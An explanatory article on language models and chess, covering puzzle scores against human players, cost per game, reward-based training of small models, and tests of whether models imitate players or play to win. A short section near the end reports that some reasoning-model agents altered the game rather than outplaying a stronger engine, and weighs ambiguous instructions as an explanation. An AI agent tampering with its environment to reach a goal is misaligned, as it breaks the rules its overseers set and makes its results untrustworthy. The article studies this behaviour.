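| A | 2400 | 15 of 20 | 2.0 minutes |
| B | 2035 | 15 of 20 | not reported |
| C | 2265 | 10 of 20 | 3.2 minutes |
| D | 1700 | 9 of 19 | 6.5 minutes |
| E | 2000 | 8 of 20 | 6.8 minutes |

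The ratings are from the US Chess Federation, except for player E's, which is from chess.com. Player D accidentally saw an engine's solution to one puzzle, so Epoch excluded that puzzle.

Twenty puzzles are too few to rank these players. A score of 15 out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate from about 53% to 89%, and player B, rated 2035, did better than player C, rated 2265. Together the five players solved 57 of 99 puzzles, or 58%. Their sample was harder than the full set, and the average AI model scored 5.4 percentage points lower on it. Subtracting that from GPT-5.6 Sol's 64% gives about 59%, which is close to the human average and below the two best players.

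GPT-5.6 Sol solves puzzles like a strong club player, but on the Lichess-scale board its rating is at most 1587, slightly below that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model from 2023. Finding a hard move and avoiding bad ones over a whole game are partly separate skills. One bad oversight in a game can undo 30 good moves, and a second illegal attempt ends the game, while a mistake in one puzzle has no effect on the next. The puzzles also allow very long analysis.

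### What a game costs

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct writes only a few tokens per move, and a game on the Lichess-scale board costs about 3.6 cents. Gemini 3 Pro, the first reasoning model to pass it, costs about 60 times as much, and GPT-6 Astra at least 44 times. Later models have narrowed the gap. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Argon has nearly the same rating as Gemini 3.1 Pro and costs less than 10 cents a game, under three times the price of the completion model.

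Spending more on reasoning does not reliably improve play. At its highest setting, GPT-5.5 costs at least $4.20 a game and has a rating of 501, about the same as at its lowest setting, which costs at least 50 cents. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating rises from 1225 at low effort to 1587 at high effort, then is 1495 at the next setting up, a difference within the margin of error. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort costs three and a half times as much as medium. These costs are averages based on what providers charge. Games that end early in a forfeit cost less, so a low average can be a sign of bad play.

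The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* combines price and strength in one number by dividing the cost per game by the rating and multiplying by 1,000. But the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary, and moving it can change which model looks like better value. For example, if one model costs $1.00 a game with a rating of 500 and another costs $1.80 with a rating of 1000, the measure gives $2.00 for the first and $1.80 for the second, so the second looks like better value. Adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction about any game, but the figures would become $1.00 and $1.20, and the first would look like better value. It is safer to compare the prices of two models of similar strength in the same pool.

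## Training a language model to reason about chess

Developers have published little about how they trained the reasoning models on these leaderboards, but several research teams have trained small open models on chess and reported their data, rewards and results in detail. Their experiments show how a model changes when it learns from the quality of its moves instead of from moves that people played.

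### Imitation loss and reward

When a model learns from game records, each recorded move m in a position x contributes the loss

L = −log p(m | x)

The loss is small when the model gives the recorded move a high probability. The average loss over many games is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often players chose each move.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a trace z that ends in a move m, and earns a reward R(x, m) that depends on the position and the move but not on the trace. Training raises the expected reward

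J = E[R(x, m)], where the model itself produces z and m

All three experiments below maximise this with a method called GRPO or a close relative of it. The model attempts the same position several times, and attempt i has the advantage

A_i = R_i − (average reward of all attempts at this position)

GRPO also divides this by the spread of the rewards. Training then raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in attempts with a negative advantage.

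The two signals can pull in opposite directions. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 Nd4, Black seems to have left the pawn on e5 for White's knight to take. It is a trap. After 4. Nxe5 Qg5, the queen attacks both the knight and the pawn on g2, and the tempting 5. Nxf7 loses to 5... Qxg2 6. Rf1 Qxe4+ 7. Be2 Nf3, checkmate. White does better to exchange knights with 4. Nxd4. Suppose that amateurs' games and an engine's estimates look like this (the figures are invented):

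| White's move | Share of games | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Nxe5 | 50% | 40% |
| Nxd4 | 30% | 65% |
| c3 | 20% | 60% |

A model that reproduces these shares exactly has an average loss of 1.03. A model that gives Nxd4 a probability of 90% and the other two moves 5% each has a loss of 2.13, so further training on these games would push it back towards the trap. Sampling at a low temperature would make the first model play worse, because the most common move is the bad one. If the reward is the chance of winning, the second model does better, with an average reward of 0.635 compared with 0.515 for the first.

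Suppose four of the model's eight attempts end in Nxe5, three in Nxd4 and one in c3. A binary reward of 1 for the best move and 0 for any other gives the Nxd4 attempts an advantage of +0.625 and all the others −0.375, although c3 is almost as good as Nxd4. A graded reward equal to the chance of winning gives advantages of about +0.13 for Nxd4, +0.08 for c3 and −0.12 for Nxe5. If no attempt ends in Nxd4, every binary reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the position.

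Traces in which the model considers the reply Qg5 should end in Nxe5 less often, so the reward can reinforce looking ahead. But a trace in which the model rejects Nxe5 for a false reason gets the same reward, and training also makes the false statements in that trace more likely.

A third method, supervised fine-tuning on an engine's moves, keeps the imitation loss but replaces the player's move with the choice of the engine, which plays far better. In the example, every label would be Nxd4.

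### Fine-tuning on moves alone

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, used only this third method. Their model, ChessLLM, learned from positions in FEN paired with best moves, without written analysis. They report a rating of 1788 against Stockfish when the model could sample ten times. Data from long games gave a rating 350 points higher than data from short ones.

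The rating is probably too high. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Ethan Tang (2026) recalculated it from the 100-game matches against Stockfish's levels 0 to 2 and got 1530. The original figure came from updating the rating after each game with an undisclosed adjustment factor. He also considers ten attempts per move too lenient. According to him, 99.11% of ChessLLM's moves were legal on the first attempt. At that rate, it would get through 40 moves without an illegal move about 70% of the time.

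Ethan Tang's KinGPT is a very small model, with 25 million parameters, that outputs only moves. The best version was trained on 13.4 million positions, nearly all from Lichess puzzles, and found a correct move in 84.6% of positions from mating puzzles it had not seen. Another version, trained on only 54,681 positions from engine games, found a correct move in 2.2% of the same positions, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal. The training sets differed in both the number and the kind of positions, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

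Fine-tuning on moves can make a small model better than a general reasoning model at a narrow task. In *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed* (2024), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained to pick the better of two moves without seeing explanations. It chose correctly 63.5% of the time, against 53.1% for GPT-4 and 51.5% for o1-mini, which was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The project also trained models on positions with written notes on strategy and tactics, and according to the abstract, explanations can improve the models' reasoning.

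### Reward without enough chess knowledge

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, tested whether rewards could train a model to reason about chess without examples of such reasoning. They trained three base models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. The prompt contained the FEN and the legal moves, with instructions to compare candidate moves and consider the opponent's replies. Each model saw each position once and made eight attempts at it.

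The team compared a binary reward for finding the puzzle's solution with a graded reward. The graded reward came from a chess network trained on 15 billion Stockfish evaluations to estimate the chance of winning. The team also gave small rewards for using the right format and writing in English.

The graded reward generally worked better than the binary one. With the binary reward, the smaller Qwen model and the Llama model failed to learn at all, and a printed sample from the Llama model soon turns into unrelated words. But even the best models levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move matched. The paper reports that chess models rated 1800 score 66.5%. Models trained directly on the solutions, without reasoning, did worse than those trained with the graded reward.

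One of the larger Qwen model's traces shows what this training left unsolved. White is to move here:

```
8 | . . . . . . k .
7 | . r . . . p . .
6 | . . . . p . p .
5 | . . . p Q . . p
4 | . . . r . . . P
3 | . . . . . . . .
2 | . . . . . P P .
1 | . . . . . . K .
    a b c d e f g h
```

White's queen on e5 can take the undefended rook on d4. The model instead groups that capture with the "more defensive moves" and takes the pawn on d5, where either the e6 pawn or the rook can capture the queen. Its trace also mentions two queens and a rook on the first rank, but White has one queen and no rook. The model had learned from the reward to write an orderly comparison of moves, but it still misread this position.

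To find out whether the models lacked good examples of reasoning, the team first fine-tuned the two larger ones on about 1,000 traces from o3. The models' own traces became more thorough, but further reinforcement learning led to a similar plateau, and the Llama model performed worse than it had without the examples.

Hwang and colleagues attribute the plateau to too little chess in pretraining. Given a FEN and one to five moves, none of the models they tested ever wrote the resulting FEN correctly, although this is a strict test if a wrong move counter also counts as an error. Reinforcement learning produced no meaningful progress without a list of legal moves. Replacing the FEN with the game record made little difference, so these models apparently lacked the hidden skill that game records bring out in OpenAI's models.

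The explanation is plausible but untested, because the team did not measure how much chess data the models were trained on. The prompt may also have offered a shortcut. It listed legal moves in standard notation, which marks captures, checks and checkmates, so a model can solve every mate in one by picking the move marked #. In one sample, the smaller Qwen model places the black king in the centre instead of the corner, but still correctly chooses Qg7#.

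This may also explain why the models learned much less well with UCI notation, which has no such marks. The paper suggests instead that the models had seen more standard notation in pretraining. Researchers could test the two explanations by removing the marks from standard notation.

### Examples first, then reward

*ChessArena* gave its model far more preparation. The paper started with Qwen3-8B, which ranked near the bottom of its tournament, and fine-tuned it on about 12,300 chess texts, including forum discussions, explanations by GPT-4 and notation exercises. It then added about 21,900 answers by larger models, mostly written analyses followed by a move, keeping only those whose move was among Stockfish's top three.

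For the reinforcement learning stage, they used 56,000 positions from Lichess, four times each, and the reward

R = 0.1 × (correct format) + 0.3 × (legal move) + 0.6 × (one of the three best moves)

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A legal but poor move in the right format thus earns 0.4, so a model that often breaks the rules can improve before it finds good moves. The results after each stage were:

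| Stage | Rating, legal moves listed | Top-three moves, legal moves listed | Legal moves, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1335 | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Chess texts | not given | 13.6% | 15.1% |
| Selected answers | 1612 | 23.4% | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1776 | 40.2% | 87.6% |

Before training, the model chose moves no better than the random player (14.8%). Training on chess texts alone barely changed this. The last training stage seems to have helped a great deal, although the final rating is based on only 16 games and its 164-point increase could be due to chance.

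The increase in top-three moves is better evidence, but the 40.2% figure may not apply to other positions, because the team selected the test positions partly by how often the finished model succeeded on them. On a separate set of Lichess puzzles, the model went from solving 1.4% to solving 10.5%. Its rating was 1472 when it was not given a list of legal moves. The researchers concede that it may still rely on memorisation.

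*ChessArena* also tested a graded reward based on where a move ranks among all legal moves. The resulting model found a top-three move in only 12.7% of positions, even with the legal moves listed, which is worse than before reinforcement learning. This seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues, who got better results with graded rewards. But the two binary rewards differ, since *ChessArena*'s accepts any of three moves and its model already found one of them fairly often. A binary reward is much less informative for a model that almost never succeeds. The comparison is also unfair because the graded version trained on only 10,000 positions.

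Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, took more care over the source of the reasoning. A language model can explain a puzzle's solution in words but often gets the move wrong, so they used Stockfish, which can find the solution but can't explain it, to calculate the best line for each puzzle. They gave this line to Gemini 3 Flash, along with the puzzle's themes and the location of every piece, and Gemini wrote four to ten sentences of analysis as if it did not know the answer.

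The team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 39,609 of these explanations, then used reinforcement learning on another 39,585 puzzles with a binary reward for the best move. On 900 test puzzles, the share of correct first moves rose from near zero to 40.9% after fine-tuning and 48.1% after reinforcement learning. The second increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The finished model, C1, wrote about 178 tokens per puzzle, while GPT-5 scored 76.7% but wrote about 12,200.

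C1 did better than Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 40.8% without help. The paper describes this as a student surpassing its teacher, but Gemini was given Stockfish's solutions when it wrote the training examples. The chess in those examples therefore came mainly from the engine, which is still far stronger than C1.

Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of fine-tuning data, reaching roughly 20% with about 8,000 examples and 29.7% with 16,000. The failure of 1,000 o3 traces in the earlier experiment is therefore less surprising, and may be due more to the small number of examples than to any weakness of written reasoning. The gains from reinforcement learning were uneven. Accuracy rose from 51% to 65% on beginners' puzzles but fell from 26% to 22% on experts' puzzles, although with 100 puzzles in each group, the fall could be chance. Tang and colleagues suspect that explanations of hard puzzles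 often miss the real reason for the move, which would leave reinforcement learning with less sound reasoning to reinforce.

Ethan Tang questions whether the written reasoning explains C1's success. On the same 20 puzzle themes, though with different puzzles, KinGPT found 70.3% of first moves and C1 found 53.6%. A high puzzle score therefore doesn't require reasoning in words. But KinGPT was trained on about 170 times as many positions as C1 was across both stages, so explanations may still make learning more efficient. Training C1's base model on the same puzzles without the explanations would test this.

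He also points out that C1's reward checks only the final move, so a higher score is no evidence that the explanations are true. He suggests rewarding accurate traces as well, for example by having the model write out the FEN after each move it considers so that a program could check every step.

### Adding skill or drawing it out

The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison of their scores, but the differences in preparation are informative:

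| | Hwang and colleagues | *ChessArena* | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 to 8 billion | 8 billion | 4 billion |
| Examples before reinforcement learning | none, or about 1,000 | about 34,200 | 39,609 |
| Positions for reinforcement learning | 19,200 | 56,000 | 39,585 |
| Result | 25–30% of whole puzzles | 10.5% of whole puzzles | 48.1% of first moves |

According to Tang and colleagues, reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Probability supports this. If a model finds the best move in 5% of its attempts, it has an 81% chance of finding it at least once in 32 attempts. If it succeeds in only 0.1% of attempts, that chance falls to 3%, so it learns nothing from most positions.

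A model given a list of legal moves can earn rewards by guessing, even if it knows no chess. If it picks at random from 30 moves, it will hit the best one at least once in eight attempts 24% of the time. Training would then reinforce whatever it had written before the lucky guess. The model can therefore be rewarded often enough to learn from, but learn very little about how to analyse a position.

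C1's results fit the view that reinforcement learning mostly improves a model's use of skill it already has, since about 41 of its 48 percentage points came from fine-tuning. *ChessArena*'s results fit it less well, because the share of top-three moves rose more in the last stage than in the two before it. But a model that finds a good move in one attempt out of ten may only need to learn to choose it consistently, and single-attempt accuracy can't distinguish that from learning something new. A better test would be to give the model many attempts at each position before and after reinforcement learning, and check whether there are positions it can solve only afterwards.

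Training on reward can produce chess skill in principle, as Leela Chess Zero's self-play shows, although that engine also used search and played an enormous number of games. The plateau that Hwang and colleagues found is therefore evidence only about small language models trained with one pass through 19,200 positions, not about reinforcement learning in general.

Large general models can do as well without chess training from the researchers testing them. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, gave several of them 559 Lichess puzzles and a simple instruction. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4% with about 940 tokens per move. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3% with only 14 tokens per move, too few for any real analysis. Some of its skill must come from before the test, whether from chess in its pretraining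 data, later chess training or memorised puzzles. Lesort and colleagues can't rule out memorisation, because the puzzles are public.

Laboratories have not said how much chess, if any, their general reasoning models were trained on. Musk has said that xAI spent almost no effort on chess, a rare public comment, but he gave no amounts. In *ChessArena*'s tests, o3 solved about four times as many puzzles as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a gap could arise because OpenAI used more chess in pretraining, rewarded o3 for good chess moves, or trained a model that reasons better in general.

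## Imitating players or trying to win

It is hard to tell from a model's games whether it is copying players or trying to win. Both usually lead to the same move, because the people in game records were mostly trying to win too, but they differ when a player in those records would probably make a mistake.

Neither description has to involve desires. Each can be stated as a rule for choosing a move m after a given record:

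- **Imitation:** play the m with the highest P(m | record), the probability that the recorded player chose it.
- **Playing to win:** play the m with the highest V(m), the model's own estimate of its result after that move.

A model that plays to win still blunders when it overlooks something, because its estimate V can be wrong. A model that imitates players also blunders in positions where it could find the right move, if the player it is imitating would probably have missed it.

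### A game between two players rated 1200

Suppose the header gives both players a rating of 1200 and the record runs 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 Nf6 4. Ng5 d5 5. exd5, with Black to move. White's pawn on d5 attacks the knight on c6. The natural move is to recapture with 5... Nxd5, but this allows 6. Nxf7, which attacks Black's queen and rook. After 6... Kxf7 7. Qf3+, Black can keep the extra piece only by moving the king to e6, in the middle of the board. Black does better with 5... Na5, which saves the attacked knight and threatens White's bishop. Suppose the figures are as follows (they are invented):

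| Black's move | Players rated 1200 | Players rated 2600 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nxd5 | 65% | 5% | 0.35 |
| Na5 | 15% | 85% | 0.50 |
| Other moves | 20% | 10% | 0.40 |

An imitator plays Nxd5, and a low temperature only makes this more certain. A model that plays to win chooses Na5 if it sees the sacrifice on f7, but otherwise it may well play Nxd5 too. One mistake therefore proves little. It is more informative to raise Black's rating in the header to 2600 and leave everything else unchanged:

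| Model | Black rated 1200 | Black rated 2600 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Nxd5 | Na5 |
| Plays to win and sees the sacrifice | Na5 | Na5 |
| Plays to win but misses the sacrifice | Nxd5 | Nxd5 |

White's rating should stay the same because it could matter to a player trying to win as Black. For example, a risky trap may be worth setting for a weak opponent. Black's own rating doesn't affect which move is best.

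The header's result tag offers a similar test. Carlini's header listed the result as a draw, and Acher's listed it as a win for White. A model that imitates players may play Black in Acher's games like someone who went on to lose, while a model that plays to win should ignore the tag because the game isn't over.

Jiao and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the rating test on Maia-2, the network that predicts human moves at a given rating. In their test positions, Maia-2 found the best move 44% of the time when given ratings of 1200 to 1399 and 89% of the time when given ratings of 1800 to 1999. Retraining its last layer raised the 44% to 85%, so the network already contained the information needed to avoid many of its mistakes.

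The researchers selected positions where the move changes, so the improvement itself is not a discovery. They also changed both players' ratings together. But the result does show what imitation looks like in a network trained to imitate.

Engines play to win, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the first Maia networks, found that existing engines predicted human moves poorly. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that its network predicts human mistakes better than the earlier Maia networks, but that accuracy still falls as moves get worse, because bad moves vary more. *UniMaia* likewise found games between lower-rated players harder to predict. A good test therefore needs positions like the one above, where most players at a given level make the same mistake. If each player errs differently, the most likely move may still be the best one, and the two rules then give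 the same move.

### What the games fit

Most published prompts describe a strong player. Carlini's header named Kasparov and Carlsen, Dynomight's prompt asked for a grandmaster, and the prompt in *LLM CHESS* tells the model that it is a professional. A model that imitates such a player should choose good moves, just as one that plays to win would. This limits what the main observations can show:

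| Observation | Imitation | Playing to win |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct answers the Bongcloud by bringing out its own king | Fits | Hard to explain |
| It solves half as many puzzles after an absurd record | Fits | Fits if it lost track of the pieces |
| It sacrifices a rook for an attack that doesn't work | Fits | Fits if it miscalculated |
| Small models outplay everyone in their training data | Fits at low temperature | Fits |
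| Chat models rarely beat a random player | Fits only if they imitate badly | Fits if they lack the skill |
| o3 (medium) always beats a random player | Fits if it imitates a professional | Fits |

The Bongcloud reply is the clearest evidence for imitation, because even a weak player trying to win would hardly choose it. Carlini concludes that the model is continuing the game record in the most likely way rather than playing to win. This evidence comes from only one position, though. The puzzle result covers thousands of positions but has two possible explanations, and Karvonen's skill-vector experiment supports imitation only for a much smaller model.

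The rook sacrifice comes from a game the model lost to one of Carlini's colleagues. The model had built a strong position, then gave up the rook on move 21 for an attack that looked dangerous but failed. Carlini found this very human, and a person who made that sacrifice would have been trying to win.

Playing better than the people in the training data also doesn't show that a model is trying to win. Zhang and colleagues' models did so after being trained only to predict game records. Zhang and colleagues also prove that this doesn't require records from several players with different weaknesses. If a single player usually makes the best move but sometimes a random one, a perfect imitator at a low enough temperature drops the random moves and plays better than that player.

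The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo also seemed to imitate players, since it played better moves in strong players' games than in weak players' games. However, the positions also differed, and those from the weaker players' games may have been harder to play well.

### A missing goal or a missing skill

Saplin watched chat models move pieces back and forth until their games reached the move limit, and remarked that it was "as if an LLM had no goal to win". He wondered whether it would help to tell the models about the limit or to instruct them to win. In the prompt printed in *LLM CHESS*, the model is asked to choose an action, with no mention of the limit or of winning. But o3 (medium) received the same prompt and gave checkmate in every game, so the missing instruction can't fully explain the draws.

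A model that tries to win but lacks the skill to give checkmate would produce the same draws. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that separates the two. They define goal-directedness as

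GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's ability − random result)

A model that makes full use of its ability scores 1 even if it does badly at the task, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking scored 62.2% against the random player, where random moves would score about 50%. If the model were capable of scoring 95%, its GD would be 12.2 / 45, or about 0.27. If it could score at most 65%, its GD would be 12.2 / 15, or about 0.81. The same score could come from a capable model that uses little of its skill or a weak one that uses most of it.

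Everitt and colleagues estimate a model's ability from its performance on separate subtasks. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that contain random errors. Most models could estimate a block's height reasonably well on its own, but did much worse as part of building the tower, often because they took too few measurements. Most of the eight models tested did not use their full ability, and prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. The eight included GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which rarely beat the random player at chess. Saplin's suspicion is therefore plausible, but adding "win" to the prompt might not change much.

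The same method would work for chess. A researcher could ask a model to find the mate in positions with a mate in one, then count how often it plays such mates when they arise in its own games. A model that found 80% when asked but played only 20% in games would have a skill it wasn't using, while one that scored 20% on both would lack the skill. *LLM CHESS* counts blunders and best moves but does not count missed mates separately.

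Even a model that wins regularly may only have a habit of making good moves, which training on rewards for move quality could produce. Everitt and colleagues cite psychological research that distinguishes habits from goal-directed behaviour by how they respond when the value of an outcome changes. In chess, a researcher could tell the model that a draw counts as a win for Black, as in an Armageddon game, and give it a position where Black can force a draw or play on with good but uncertain chances. A model that chooses moves by their outcome should take the draw, while one with a fixed habit would play on as it would under normal rules.

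### Agents that altered the game

According to *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025), researchers reported in early 2025 that some reasoning-model agents altered the game instead of outplaying their opponent when told to beat a far stronger engine.

This could mean that the agents put winning above the rules. But the instruction may also have been ambiguous. A person told to beat an opponent that nobody could beat by ordinary play might reasonably conclude that the task was not really to play chess. An agent that took the instruction literally could conclude the same without disregarding any rule it had recognised.

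Clearer instructions would help decide between these readings. If the prompt said that only a win by legal moves counted, an agent that had misunderstood the task should stop interfering, while one that put the outcome first might continue. Researchers would need to try several wordings, because a small change in a prompt can have a large effect. On either reading, the agents pursued a result that the prompt had asked for, so their behaviour doesn't show what a model aims at, if anything, when a prompt only asks for the next move.

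The reports also don't allow a comparison with completion models. In Carlini's and Acher's experiments, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could only write text, from which the harness took a move. It could not interfere with the game, so its failure to do so isn't evidence about its goals. The same applies to o3 in *LLM CHESS*, where the three available commands gave it no way to interfere.

### Separating training, prompt and actions

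The training, prompt and available actions all differ between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on a bare game record and o3 in a conversation. The available actions alone can make a large difference, as they did for o4-mini (low) in *LLM CHESS* when it only had to name a move.

A controlled comparison would start with two copies of one open model. Researchers would train both on the same game records, then train only the second with a reward for move quality. The first would get an equal amount of further training on records, so that the two had seen the same positions equally often. Both copies would then face the same test positions under every combination of these conditions:

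| Factor | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Training | Records only, or records followed by reward |
| Rating of the side to move | 1200 or 2600 |
| Instruction | None, or an instruction to choose the move most likely to win |
| Actions | Name a move at once, or write an analysis first |

The test positions would be ones where most players rated 1200 make the same mistake and an engine finds a clearly better move. The main measure would be the rating effect:

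rating effect = share of mistakes at 1200 − share of mistakes at 2600

With the invented figures above, an imitator would have a rating effect of 65 − 5 = 60 percentage points. A model that plays to win should have an effect near zero, whatever its strength. Its share of mistakes would show how strong it is. With 400 positions, the margin of error on the difference would be at most about 7 points. A model that simply ignores ratings would also show no effect, so researchers would first have to confirm that the copy trained only on records responds to ratings.

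If the second copy showed a much smaller effect than the first with the same prompt and actions, the reward would have moved it away from imitation. If the effect disappeared only when the model could write an analysis, the cause would be that analysis, perhaps in combination with the reward. The instruction matters because a model could reasonably take a 1200 rating as a request for a typical move at that level. If telling the model to win removed the effect, its earlier mistakes would have come from how it understood the task.

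Researchers would also have to check that both copies still follow instructions, since chess training seemed to weaken this ability in *UniMaia*. Its prompts state both players' ratings in ordinary sentences, so the same test could be run in a conversation. In a further condition, researchers could ask the model to predict the recorded player's move. If the model made the typical mistake when asked to predict but avoided it when asked to win, it would be able to imitate players and to play for a win, and the prompt would determine which it did.
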